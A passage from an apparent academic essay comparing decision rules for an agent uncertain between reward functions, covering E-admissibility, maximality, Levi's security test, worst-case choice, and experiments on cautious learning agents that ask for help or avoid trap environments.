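The toss is also still a gamble. If R1 is right, the agent ends up with 12 half the time and 4 half the time, whereas Steady would have given it 7. In Levi's first version, it loses 45 half the time. Whether this counts against the toss depends on what the numbers mean. Under the usual axioms of expected utility, an even chance of 12 or 4 is as good as a sure 8, because the utilities already include the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that accepts R1 in that sense can't object that the toss is risky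 by R1's standards. If the numbers are sums of money or lives saved, an agent could reasonably prefer a sure 7 to a toss that averages 8.

Even with proper utilities, the agent has to stick to the outcome of the coin toss. Suppose the coin selects P and Steady is still available. The agent then compares P's 12, 4 and 8 with Steady's 7, 7 and 7, just as it did before the toss, and neither option dominates the other. If it wanted Steady because P might be worth only 4, that reason still applies. Tossing the coin and following the result is a better plan than Steady, but an agent that can reconsider after the toss may not carry it out.

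### A compromise that no coin beats

Raise Steady's value from 7 to 8.5 under every candidate, and the defence no longer applies. Consider any lottery over P, Q and Bold, and let b be the chance that it selects Bold. P and Q each average 8 across R1 and R2, while Bold averages −100, so the lottery's average across those two reward functions is

8·(1 − b) − 100·b = 8 − 108·b.

This is never above 8, so the lottery is worth 8 or less under R1 or under R2. No lottery beats Steady under both.

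If the set contains only the three reward functions, the rule still forbids Steady, because its value of 8.5 is not the highest under any of them. The rule permits Steady once the set includes every weighted average of the three. With a third of the weight on each function, Steady is worth 8.5, P and Q are worth 8, and Bold is worth −50. More generally, Steady is best whenever the weights on R1 and R2 differ by no more than 0.125 and R3's weight is no more than about 0.723. The theorem does not cover the set of three functions alone, because that set does not contain the averages of its members.

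With the bare list, the rule would still forbid Steady if Steady were worth 11.9. Steady would then be within 0.1 of the best option under R1 and R2, and ahead of P and Q under R3. The rule would still permit P, which could leave the agent with 4, and Bold, which could leave the agent with −100. Steady would become E-admissible only at 12, where it would tie for first place.

Levi uses the same contrast to argue for including weighted averages. In the dispute between George and Tony over the Iraq War, both leaders rank phased withdrawal second. If only their own evaluations are permissible, the rule prohibits phased withdrawal however good each of them thinks it is. Levi gives each leader's favourite policy a value of 1 and his least favourite a value of 0. He calls phased withdrawal "second worst" if both leaders value it below 0.5. No weighting then makes it best, because one leader's favourite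 always has a weighted average of at least 0.5. If both leaders value phased withdrawal at 0.5 or more, it is best at equal weights, so the rule permits it.

Levi finds it attractive that whether a compromise is allowed should depend on how good it is, and he counts this as a strong case for averaging. But he overlooks split cases when he states the test. He treats being second worst as necessary for exclusion, but a policy worth 0.6 to George and 0.3 to Tony is never best either. At equal weights it scores 0.45, against 0.5 for each of the extremes. A compromise can be best at some weighting only if its two values add up to at least 1. A lottery that selects George's favourite with a chance of 0.65, and Tony's otherwise, gives George 0.65 and Tony 0.35, which is better for both than the compromise.

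Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a case where the bare list seems to give the better answer. Two medical experts disagree about whether a patient is allergic, and so about which of two treatments is better. A third plan chooses the treatment according to whether the day is sunny or cloudy, with a fee of 0.01 for checking the weather.

| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 0.60 | 0.40 |
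| Second treatment | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both experts think the weather is unrelated to the allergy, and both reject the third plan, so the rule forbids the plan if the set contains only their two opinions. Adding the averages of those opinions makes the plan permissible, because under an equal average the weather becomes evidence about the allergy, and the plan is worth 0.55 while each treatment is worth 0.50.

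The weather plan and the improved Steady have similar numbers. Both are compromises that come second in each column, and no coin flip beats either. Yet it seems wrong to permit the weather plan and right to permit Steady at 8.5. In the medical case, the trouble is that averaging the probabilities connects two events that neither expert believes are connected. If the probabilities are known and only the reward functions are in doubt, averaging the reward functions cannot create such a connection, so the medical example is a weaker reason for keeping the bare list in that case.

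### What maximality keeps

Maximality permits Steady at 7 and at 8.5, and it permits refusing in both of Levi's versions. An agent that has no coin and wants the cautious option can take it without violating maximality.

Levi objects that maximality leaves out relevant information. In both of his versions, no option beats another under every probability, so comparing options in pairs cannot distinguish the versions. He shows that maximality permits exactly the options that come first in some ranking consistent with the comparisons on which all the evaluations agree. Here they agree on none, so any ranking of the three options is allowed, including one with the refusal first. But in the first version, the refusal does not come first under any probability in the agent's set.

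The objection has some force when the compromise is poor. If Steady were worth only 4.1, maximality would still permit it, because it would beat P under R2, Q under R1 and Bold under both. Yet a coin toss would be worth nearly twice as much under every candidate. Someone who defends Steady as a sensible hedge at 7 might not defend it at 4.1, but maximality permits it at both values unless the coin toss is available.

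| Steady's value | E-admissibility, bare list | E-admissibility, all weightings | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | forbids | forbids | permits |
| 7 | forbids | forbids | permits |
| 8.5 | forbids | permits | permits |
| 11.9 | forbids | permits | permits |

Maximality lets the agent be cautious but doesn't require it. All three rules permit Bold in every row, because no other option comes close to Bold's 50 under R3. If the coin toss were on the menu, maximality would rule out Steady at 4.1 and at 7 but would still permit Bold.

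## Choosing among the permitted options

A defender of E-admissibility can admit that the rule permits Bold but deny that it is reckless, because permitting an option doesn't mean recommending it. The agent can choose P or Q instead.

Bradley makes this reply more precise by distinguishing two ways to read a set-valued rule. On the strong reading, the rule endorses every option it returns, and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak reading, the rule means only that the agent should reject the options it leaves out. Bradley compares this to a "vegetarian choice function" that rejects every dish containing meat. The remaining dishes need not be equally good, and some may be awful.

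The strong reading doesn't fit E-admissibility. If P, Q and Bold were equally good, any option better than P would also be better than Q and Bold. An option worth 13, 5 and 9 would dominate P, since it is worth one more than P under every candidate. But if it were added, Q would still be best under R2 and Bold under R3, so the rule would still permit both. These options are good in different ways, and the rule doesn't rank them against each other.

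On the weak reading, the rule does not recommend Bold. It only rejects options, and in the table it rejects only Steady. Bradley notes that even on this reading, rejecting an option counts as finding "a real flaw" in it. A defender of the rule therefore has to find a real flaw in Steady, which is worth 7 whatever happens, while the rule does not reject Bold, which may be worth −100. Bradley prefers maximality, which rejects less, and treats it as a necessary but not sufficient condition on rational choice.

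An agent certain of R3 must take Bold, whereas an agent that keeps all three candidates may take P and be sure of at least 4. Its uncertainty allows a better result but doesn't guarantee one, because E-admissibility leaves open how the agent chooses among P, Q and Bold.

### Picking at random

The agent could pick arbitrarily, for example by taking the first permitted option in alphabetical order, which is Bold. A fairer procedure is to draw one candidate at random and take the option that is best under it. If each candidate is equally likely to be drawn, the agent takes P, Q and Bold a third of the time each.

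| Procedure | R1 | R2 | R3 | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a candidate at random | −28 | −28 | 22 | −11.3 |
| Take P | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Take Q | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Lowering the weight on R3 makes Bold less likely, but an agent that draws at random will still sometimes take Bold unless that weight is zero. Suppose the agent gives R3 a weight of 10% and R1 and R2 45% each, and draws in those proportions. It then takes Bold one time in ten, and its average result is −1.3. An agent that maximised the average under the same weights would never take Bold, because that would require a weight on R3 of at least 72%.

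The chance of taking Bold also depends on how the agent lists the candidates. If it adds 97 that rank the options as R1 or R2 does, it draws R3, and so takes Bold, only one time in a hundred. If it splits R3 into nine slight variants that all put Bold first, it takes Bold nine times in eleven. Drawing from the permitted options instead avoids this dependence, but then the chance of Bold is a third, however many candidates rank another option first.

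Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it is a standard method for agents that learn from repeated choices. It is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 with the choice between two medical treatments in mind. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis and draws one in proportion to those probabilities. It takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, observes the result, updates the probabilities and draws again. The chance that it picks an action therefore equals the current probability that the action is best. This helps the agent explore, because it keeps trying actions that may turn out best and drops them as evidence against them builds up. An agent that always took the action with the highest current average could abandon a good treatment after a few unlucky results.

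This rationale assumes that the agent learns from its choices and can withstand the bad ones. If it faces the table repeatedly and sees the value it receives each time, it can identify the right candidate after one trial of P, which is worth 12 under R1, 4 under R2 and 8 under R3. It can't distinguish R1 from R2 by trying Bold, which is worth −100 under both. Bold is the most dangerous of the three options to try and the least informative, yet with equal weights the agent tries it first a third of the time. If the agent chooses only once, or never finds out what its choice was worth, it takes the same risk without learning anything.

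### Following one candidate throughout

Random picking can go wrong even when none of the options is dangerous. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) consider an agent that doesn't yet know which decision it will face. They apply its decision rule to "picking strategies", each of which fixes what the agent would pick in every decision it might face.

In one of their examples, the agent faces one of two decisions. In both, it can take £10 for sure or a bet that pays £20. The bet pays if some event X does not happen in the first decision, and if X does happen in the second. Suppose that the two decisions are equally likely whether or not X happens, and that the agent's set contains just two probabilities for X, 0.3 and 0.7. E-admissibility then permits both options in each decision. The strategies have the following expected payoffs in pounds.

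| Strategy | Chance of X is 0.3 | Chance of X is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure £10 in both decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Take the bet in both decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Bet against X, otherwise take £10 | 12 | 8 |
| Bet on X, otherwise take £10 | 8 | 12 |

Always taking the sure £10 is not best in either column, so E-admissibility forbids it as a strategy, although it permits each of those choices on its own. Tossing a fair coin in each decision also averages 10 and is forbidden for the same reason. If the set also contained a probability of 0.5, every strategy would tie at that probability and the rule would permit them all. Pettigrew and colleagues prove more generally that if every probability function in the set treats the state of the world as independent of which decision the agent faces, E-admissibility permits only strategies that maximise expected utility under a single member of the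 set.

The random draw from the table has a similar defect. Its values are −28, −28 and 22, none of which is the highest in its column, so the rule forbids it if the set is just the list of candidates. If the set includes every weighting, the rule permits the draw only because P, Q and Bold all tie at 8 when R3 has a weight of exactly 0.72 and R1 and R2 share the rest equally.

The agent should therefore choose one member of its set and let that member determine all its picks. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how far this differs from the view that an agent must have one precise probability function, chosen from the several that the evidence permits. They leave the question open, but note that their agent still finds some options incomparable, which an agent with precise probabilities never does. They also concede that someone might see no value in coordinating a choice with other choices that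 will never come up.

This kind of consistency doesn't make an agent cautious. An agent that follows R3 in every decision is perfectly consistent, but it still chooses Bold.

### Security as a second test

To avoid Bold, the agent needs a reason to prefer P or Q that E-admissibility doesn't provide. Levi allows the agent to adopt a secondary criterion for choosing among the E-admissible options, and his main example is security. Under this criterion, the agent finds each E-admissible option's lowest expected value across its set of probability functions and keeps the options with the highest minimum. Levi calls these options S-admissible.

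In the table, P and Q each have a lowest value of 4 and Bold has −100, so security removes Bold. It can't bring back Steady, which E-admissibility has already excluded even though its lowest value, 7, is higher than any other option's. With a bare list of candidates, Steady would be excluded even if it were worth 11.9 under all three, and the agent would still end up with an option that might be worth only 4.

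The S-admissibility test sometimes removes no options. In Levi's first pair of gambles, where each wins 55 or loses 45, both gambles are S-admissible because they have the same lowest expected value. Refusing both has a security level of 0, but it isn't E-admissible, so an agent that cares about security must still risk losing 45.

Peter Walley would apply the same test to the maximal options, which in the table means all four.

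| Order of tests | Options left after the first test | Their lowest values | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, then security | P, Q, Bold | 4, 4, −100 | P or Q |
| Maximality, then security | P, Q, Bold, Steady | 4, 4, −100, 7 | Steady |

The option with the highest worst case is always maximal. Levi observes that using security after maximality therefore gives the same result as using it alone. Walley, though, treats security as one of several secondary criteria an agent might use, and he doesn't recommend it over the others.

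The two orders agree if the menu includes every lottery over its options and the set includes every weighting, because both rules then permit the same options. Security selects a fair coin toss between P and Q, which is worth 8 under every candidate. The disagreement between Levi and Walley over Steady therefore matters only if the agent cannot choose by tossing a coin.

Even with a coin, the result depends on what "security" means. Levi points out that it can mean the lowest expected value, the worst possible outcome, or something else. The fair toss has a lowest expected value of 8, but its worst outcome is 4, because the coin may select P when R2 is right. An agent that cared about worst outcomes would consider the toss no more secure than P.

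Walley worried that security could cost an agent money over a series of choices. An agent offered Levi's two gambles one at a time would refuse each and gain nothing, although together they guarantee a gain of 10. The table has a similar case, if values add up across choices. An agent that chooses between P and Steady and then between Q and Steady takes Steady twice and gets 14, while P followed by Q would be worth 16 under every candidate. Levi replies that an agent that expects both decisions should consider them together, and that one that doesn't expect the second needn't worry. If it is unsure whether the second will come, it can include that uncertainty in its calculation. This is a good answer for an agent that can foresee the second decision, but one that can't will still get 14 instead of 16.

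### A value and not a belief

Levi does not require agents to use security as their secondary criterion. They may use another or none, so an agent that takes Bold is not irrational by his standards. On his account, security produces caution only in agents that already want to be cautious.

He also denies that the test is pessimistic. An agent can look at the lowest expected value without believing that the worst case is likely. Its probabilities cannot narrow the choice further once they have determined which options are E-admissible, and the concern for security expresses "a secondary aspect of the goals and values" of the agent. On this view, an agent can reject Bold without becoming less open to R3.

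This explanation is harder to apply when the reward function is in doubt. In Levi's example, the utilities are settled and only the probabilities are in doubt, so the agent can value security in addition to other things. In the table, the three candidates are meant to be rival accounts of everything that matters, and none of them includes security. An agent torn between its own values might also value security and have no doubt about that. An agent trying to serve another person would need reason to think that the person values security too, or it would be acting on a value of its own. The test also compares Bold's −100 under R1 with P's 4 under R2, which assumes that the two reward functions are on the same scale.

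### When an unchosen option reverses the choice

Adding security to E-admissibility has a side effect, which Bradley illustrates with three bets on a coin whose bias is completely unknown.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| t | £10 | £0 |
| u | £3 | £3 |
| v | −£1 | £8 |

If only t and u are available, both are E-admissible, because t is better when the chance of heads is above 0.3 and u is better when it is below. Security then selects u, whose lowest expected value is 3, against 0 for t. If v is also available, it is better than u when the chance of heads is below 5/9, and t is better than u when the chance is above 0.3. Together these ranges cover every chance of heads, so u is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Security then selects t, whose lowest expected value is 0, against −1 for v. Adding v therefore makes the agent switch from u to t, even though it doesn't choose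 v.

The table contains the same reversal. If the menu holds only P and Steady, both are E-admissible and security selects Steady. Once Q is added, Steady is no longer E-admissible, and the agent must choose between P and Q, each of which may be worth only 4. Anyone who controls the menu could therefore move the agent from a sure 7 to a possible 4 by adding Q.

Under E-admissibility alone, removing options from the menu never turns a remaining permitted option into a forbidden one, because an option that is best under some reward function is still best under it when other options disappear. Economists call this property α, and Bradley calls it contraction consistency. Adding security violates it. When all three bets are available, t is the agent's only acceptable choice, but if v is withdrawn, t is no longer acceptable. Bradley, who credits the observation to Teddy Seidenfeld, considers it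 a serious objection to the combined rule.

Levi knew that adding security has this effect and accepted it. In his view, property α and similar requirements suit an agent whose choices reveal a single all-things-considered ranking of the options. An agent with unresolved probabilities has no such ranking, so we shouldn't expect its choices to meet those requirements.

A defender could also say that adding v changes what the agent can achieve. A coin that selects t with a chance of 9/19 and v otherwise has an expected payoff of about £4.21 whether the bet lands heads or tails, which is better than the sure £3. That would justify dropping u in favour of the coin, but not in favour of t alone. Choosing t may pay nothing, and the agent was using security because it cared about that possibility.

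### A larger break with expected utility

Levi treats security as an addition that leaves the core of expected utility theory intact, since the agent uses it only when expected utility can't narrow the options further. On his account, the agent gives up little beyond the requirement that it can rank all its options. But choosing by security also violates the independence axiom, which requires the choice to stay the same if every option on a menu is combined, in the same proportion, with the same fixed prospect. Bradley counts this violation as a second objection to the combined rule.

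In Bradley's example, an agent must choose between two bets, c and d, on a fair die and a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands odd, c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. If the die lands even, the agent gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet it chose.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, once the die has landed odd | 10 | 0 | 0 |
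| d, once the die has landed odd | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| c, before the roll | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| d, before the roll | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Both bets are E-admissible before and after the roll, so the agent chooses by security each time. Before the roll it chooses c, because the £6 on tails makes up for c's weakness there. Once it learns that the die has landed odd, it chooses d. But its choice matters only if the die lands odd, so by its own plan it should already have been choosing for that case. An agent that foresees this switch might pay not to learn how the die landed.

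E-admissibility alone does not produce this violation. Under any one probability for heads, c is better than d before the roll exactly when it is better afterwards, and the dividing line is an even chance. The violation comes from the way security combines the outcomes for heads and tails. Each of the agent's choices is E-admissible taken separately, as Levi could reply, but the only probability that makes both choices best is one half, where c and d are tied. So someone who favors E-admissibility because it stays close to expected utility loses a good part of that advantage by adding security.

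### When nearly everything is permitted

When more options are permitted, more of the choice depends on a second test. Some critics of sets of probabilities think that this makes the approach useless. They argue that using a set helps an agent only if it spares the agent precise judgements, and that a set wide enough to do so will permit nearly every option. Worst-case reasoning has a similar problem, they argue, because every option looks catastrophic under some probability function in so wide a set. They add that no argument for maximality is as strong as the standard arguments for maximising expected utility under a single probability function. They conclude that an agent that took such a rule seriously could behave disastrously.

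Defenders of sets answer that calling this a disaster assumes what is in dispute, that an agent in deep uncertainty has some good idea of what to do. They have in mind an agent that tries to do the most good for everyone, over a very long future, when it can hardly foresee the effects of its acts. They think nearly everything may be permissible for such an agent, however strange that sounds. If this is disturbing, they say, the fault may lie with the agent's enormous goal, and adopting more precise beliefs just to get clearer advice would be a mistake. They also take "permissible" to mean only that the agent has not yet found a reason to rule the option out and can still look for one.

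The critics overstate how quickly a set becomes useless. Even when an agent is so imprecise that R3's weight ranges from 0 to 0.7, both rules exclude Bold. Bradley similarly expects that when imprecision is moderate, rejecting dominated options will often settle the choice. The criticism is stronger when the options have vast effects that differ between candidates, so that each option is best under some candidate.

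The defenders' reply reasonably defends the agent's beliefs, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid Bold. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?*, which defends indeterminate beliefs, suggests that when maximality leaves several options open, an agent can choose among them on grounds other than total utility, such as non-consequentialist constraints. A constraint against risking serious harm would exclude Bold because of its two −100s. But if R3 is right, turning Bold down also leaves the agent at least 42 worse off than taking it would. To treat the −100s as harms and the 42 as only a missed gain, the agent needs a baseline against which to measure both.

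## Ranking options by their worst case

The most direct way to exclude Bold is to drop E-admissibility and rank every option on the menu by its lowest value. Write m(x) for the lowest value that option x has under any reward function in the candidate set C:

m(x) = min over R in C of R(x).

Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest m. In the table, m is −100 for Bold, 4 for P, 4 for Q and 7 for Steady, so the agent takes Steady. Levi's security test uses the same lowest values, but he applies it only after E-admissibility has removed Steady.

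The agent no longer has to decide whether weighted averages belong in its set. An average of several values is never below the lowest of them, so adding the averages leaves every m unchanged.

Under the worst-case rule, a low enough value under any one candidate can exclude an option. Suppose the agent adds 97 reward functions that value the four options exactly as R3 does. Bold is then best under 98 of the 100 candidates, but the rule still excludes it because it is worth −100 under R1 and R2. If R3 or one of its copies is right, the agent gets 7 when it could have had 50. That loss doesn't affect the choice, because the rule compares options only by their lowest values.

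### The case for the rule

The philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin, whom Levi answered with his tennis bets, proposed the rule for agents whose probabilities rest on poor information. In their example, Miss Julie can bet on several matches. She knows the players in one match well and judges them evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in another. If she has to give a single probability for each match, she may say one half for both, which makes equal bets on the two equally good. Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought she could reasonably prefer to bet on the match she knows about. A set of probabilities can represent this difference in her knowledge, since her set is narrow for the first match and wide for the second, and the lowest expected value of a bet falls as the set widens. Their full rule also depends on how reliable each probability function is, and Bradley notes that it reduces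 to the worst-case rule when all of them are equally reliable.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989. They wanted to explain a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg had described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely than one half. On Gilboa and Schmeidler's account, people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and value each bet by its lowest expected value. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, a bet that pays $100 if it wins has a lowest expected value of $0 on the second urn and $50 on the first.

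Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. Most of the axioms are standard, but Gilboa and Schmeidler add a condition called uncertainty aversion and weaken independence so that it applies only when both options are mixed with the same sure thing. Under uncertainty aversion, an agent that finds two options equally good must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. P and Q fit this condition, since each has a lowest value of 4 and a fair toss between them is worth 8 under every candidate. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when the worst-case rule represents those preferences for some set of probabilities and some utility function.

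Uncertainty aversion is already a preference for hedging, so the theorem doesn't derive caution from uncertainty alone. A later paper separates caution from uncertainty more clearly.

### Caution as a separate premise

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give the agent two preference relations. The agent "objectively" prefers one option to another if it can convince others that this preference is right. This relation may leave some pairs of options unranked. The "subjective" relation describes what the agent will choose, and it ranks every pair because the agent has to decide. A subjective preference is rational in the weaker sense that nobody can convince the agent that the preference is wrong.

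Given some standard axioms, including independence, a set of probabilities represents the objective relation. The agent objectively finds x at least as good as y exactly when x is at least as good as y under every probability in the set. If we use reward functions in place of probabilities, the objective relation doesn't rank any two options in the table, because no two options have the same order under all three candidates.

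Write x ≽* y if x is objectively at least as good as y, and x ≽ y if x is at least as good as y for the purpose of choosing. Two further axioms connect these relations. Let s be any option whose value is the same in every state.

Consistency: if x ≽* y, then x ≽ y.

Caution: if it is not the case that x ≽* s, then s ≽ x.

Consistency means that the agent ranks one option at least as high as another whenever its expected utility is at least as high under every probability function in the agent's set. Caution means that the agent ranks a sure option at least as high as an uncertain one unless the uncertain option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability function in the set. Gilboa and colleagues proved that, given standard axioms for objective and subjective preferences, Consistency and Caution hold exactly when the agent chooses by the worst-case rule, using the same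 set that represents its objective preferences.

In the table, every candidate ranks P at least as high as a sure 4, so by Consistency P is at least as good as a sure 4. R2 ranks a sure 4.1 above P, so by Caution the sure 4.1 is at least as good as P, and the same holds for every sure amount above 4. P is therefore worth exactly a sure 4 to this agent. By the same reasoning, Q is worth a sure 4 and Bold a sure −100. Steady is a sure 7, so the agent ranks it first.

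Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation, since an agent that accepts a proof that x is at least as good as y should not choose as if x were worse. They call Caution "a much more demanding assumption". They also prove a second theorem using a stronger version of Caution, Default to Certainty, under which the agent strictly prefers the sure option unless the uncertain one has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the set. With this version, they need fewer assumptions about the agent's choices.

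Reversing Caution gives the opposite rule. Suppose the agent favours the uncertain option unless every candidate ranks the sure one at least as high. R3 ranks Bold above a sure 49.9, so Bold is at least as good as a sure 49.9. Every candidate ranks a sure 50 at least as high as Bold, so by Consistency Bold is no better than a sure 50. Bold is then worth a sure 50, P and Q are worth 12, and the agent takes Bold. This agent has the same candidates and objective preferences as the cautious one, and it also satisfies Consistency.

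Gilboa and colleagues note that, without Caution or a replacement for it, Consistency allows the agent to choose by the worst-case rule over a smaller set of probabilities than the one behind its objective preferences. If its choices also satisfy independence, that smaller set contains a single probability. An agent could therefore use all three reward functions to work out what it can prove, and then choose by R3 alone. It would respect every judgement on which the three agree and still take Bold.

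Caution therefore needs a separate premise about what an agent should do when its candidates disagree. That premise may be good, but it doesn't follow from the agent's uncertainty. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no difficulty comparing sure outcomes. With several reward functions, this means they must all assign the same value to an option such as Steady, which requires a common scale.

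### Learning when to ask for help

Recent experiments with learning agents separate the same two ingredients. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, an agent could choose one of ten actions standing for the digits, which gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or an eleventh that always gave 0.25. The researchers thought of the eleventh action as asking for help, but the agents had no indication that it was safe. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing and letters, for which the agents had never received a reward.

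The researchers represented uncertainty about rewards with many neural networks, each trained from different initial settings on the same data to predict the reward of every action. The networks made similar predictions for digits but could make different ones for a picture of a boot, so each network served as a candidate reward function.

The policy came from a method called k-of-N, which repeatedly draws N networks at random, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy against the average of those k. A 1-of-20 agent prepares for the worst of twenty draws, while a 10-of-10 agent prepares for the average. Each comparison agent maximised the rewards predicted by a single network.

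If R1, R2 and R3 in the table are equally likely to be drawn, the method becomes more cautious as the number of draws increases. With one draw, P scores its average of 8 and beats Steady's 7. With two draws, P's score is the average of the lower of the two values, about 6.2, so Steady beats both P and Q. The method is still less cautious than the strict worst-case rule, because if only one network in a hundred predicts a disaster, a sample of twenty includes that network only 18% of the time.

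The single-network agents asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. When the researchers optimised a 1-of-20 policy for all the clothing images together, the agent asked for help on up to 29% of them. When they optimised it for one image at a time, the agent asked on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, 46 and 69 times as often as the comparison agents. The letters it didn't ask about, such as o, s and l, look like digits. Its caution did little harm on familiar images, where every policy classified at least 96.9% of the digits correctly and the 1-of-20 agent asked for help less than 2% of the time.

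A single network rarely ranks asking for help first, because it estimates a value for each of the ten digits, and only one estimate has to exceed 0.25 on a strange image. E-admissibility would have the same weakness. If one network classifies the boot as a 5 and another classifies it as an 8, E-admissibility permits both answers, and asking for help may not be best under any network. The worst-case criterion ranks help first because each digit has a low value under some network, while help is worth about 0.25 under all of them.

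The agents' caution came from the worst-case criterion together with the networks' disagreement. The 10-of-10 agents had the same networks but averaged over them, and were less cautious than the agents that focused on the worst draws. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), stresses that the criterion must also be paired with an appropriate belief, and a test with less data supports this. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, a more pessimistic criterion no longer made the agents ask for help more often. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a small but steady reward, so it didn't stand out as safe. With 10% of the digits, a more pessimistic criterion again made the agents ask for help more often, and the effect was stronger than with all the digits.

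In another task, no single action was always safe. The action for digit a gave a reward of a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong, so higher digits carried larger possible gains and losses. On clothing images, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower digits on average than the agents without a worst-case criterion. The researchers then added a help action, with a reward of 1/20 when a signal showed that help was available and −11/9 when help was not available. The agents with a worst-case criterion used this action far more than the others when help was available, and never when it wasn't.

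The last task was a simulated drive. Agents earned 1 for each space they moved forward and lost twice their speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but the researchers then put some on the road. The agents without a worst-case criterion almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and a few such networks were enough to slow these agents down.

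The tasks are simple, and the method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change its situation and is uncertain only about rewards. The comparison between averaging and worst-case agents is still informative, because both had the same uncertainty and only the worst-case agents were cautious.

### Safe and risky worlds

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that was uncertain about its environment. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, a hypothesis can be a set of possible environments with no probabilities attached. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and picks the policy with the highest value.

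In the paper's first test of this kind, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step in unknown ways, so past results were no guide. The worst-case agent always pulled the second arm and was sure to average at least 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which needs a precise probability for each possible environment, could have been certain of an environment that favoured the first arm and might have averaged only 0.3. This is weak evidence for the worst-case rule because, as the paper notes, a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the ranges would also have pulled the second arm.

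The second test included a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better-paying arm could also lose 1,000. The worst-case agent assigned no probability to whether the world was risky, but it used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that initially gave the risky world a probability of either 99% or 1%. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward that an agent gave up compared with the best policy for someone who knew the world.

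| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly every world was risky, the worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that expected safety, but a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations did exactly as well as the worst-case agent. The accurate Bayesian agent assigned traps a high probability, so it avoided them by maximising expected reward. The worst-case agent didn't need accurate expectations, because it was cautious about any risky world it treated as possible, without giving that world a probability.

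The worst-case agent behaved the same way when nearly every world was safe, and its median regret there was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. It is hard to call this a mistake without saying how likely the traps are, and the worst-case agent has no estimate of that. Aryal and colleagues present the high regret as a consequence of keeping the risky worlds in the set without weights.

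### Turning down free information

A worst-case agent may also refuse useful information that is free. Bradley cites Teddy Seidenfeld's argument that agents who violate the independence axiom will pay to avoid free information. The options f and g from Schervish and colleagues show how this can happen when the probability of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Option f pays 1 in the first state, and g pays 1 in the second.

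Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and offers the agent a ticket for 0.35. The ticket pays as f does if the coin landed heads and as g does if it landed tails. Before the agent sees the coin, the ticket has an expected value of 0.5 at every probability in the set, so buying it has an expected gain of 0.15. The seller also lets the agent look at the coin for free before deciding.

If the agent looks and sees heads, the ticket is f, which has a lowest expected value of 0.25. Buying it is now worth −0.10 in the worst case, so the agent declines. If it sees tails, the ticket is g, and the agent declines for the same reason. It therefore never buys after looking and ends up with nothing. Now suppose that before looking, it can take a sure 0.10 and give up the chance to buy the ticket. If it foresees how it would behave, it takes the 0.10, even though looking and then buying would have been worth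 0.15 whichever way the coin landed.

No single probability in the set supports this choice. An agent certain that the first state has probability 0.5 would look at the coin, buy the ticket either way and expect 0.15. At 0.75, it would buy only after heads and expect 0.20. Looking at the coin and then deciding is worth at least 0.15 at every probability in the set, but the worst-case agent takes 0.10 instead.

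The same thing happens with the fair toss between P and Q. The agent prefers the toss to Steady only until it sees how the coin lands. Since the toss is worth 8 and Steady is worth 7, the agent would give up almost a full point to have someone else toss the coin and carry out the result without telling it the outcome.

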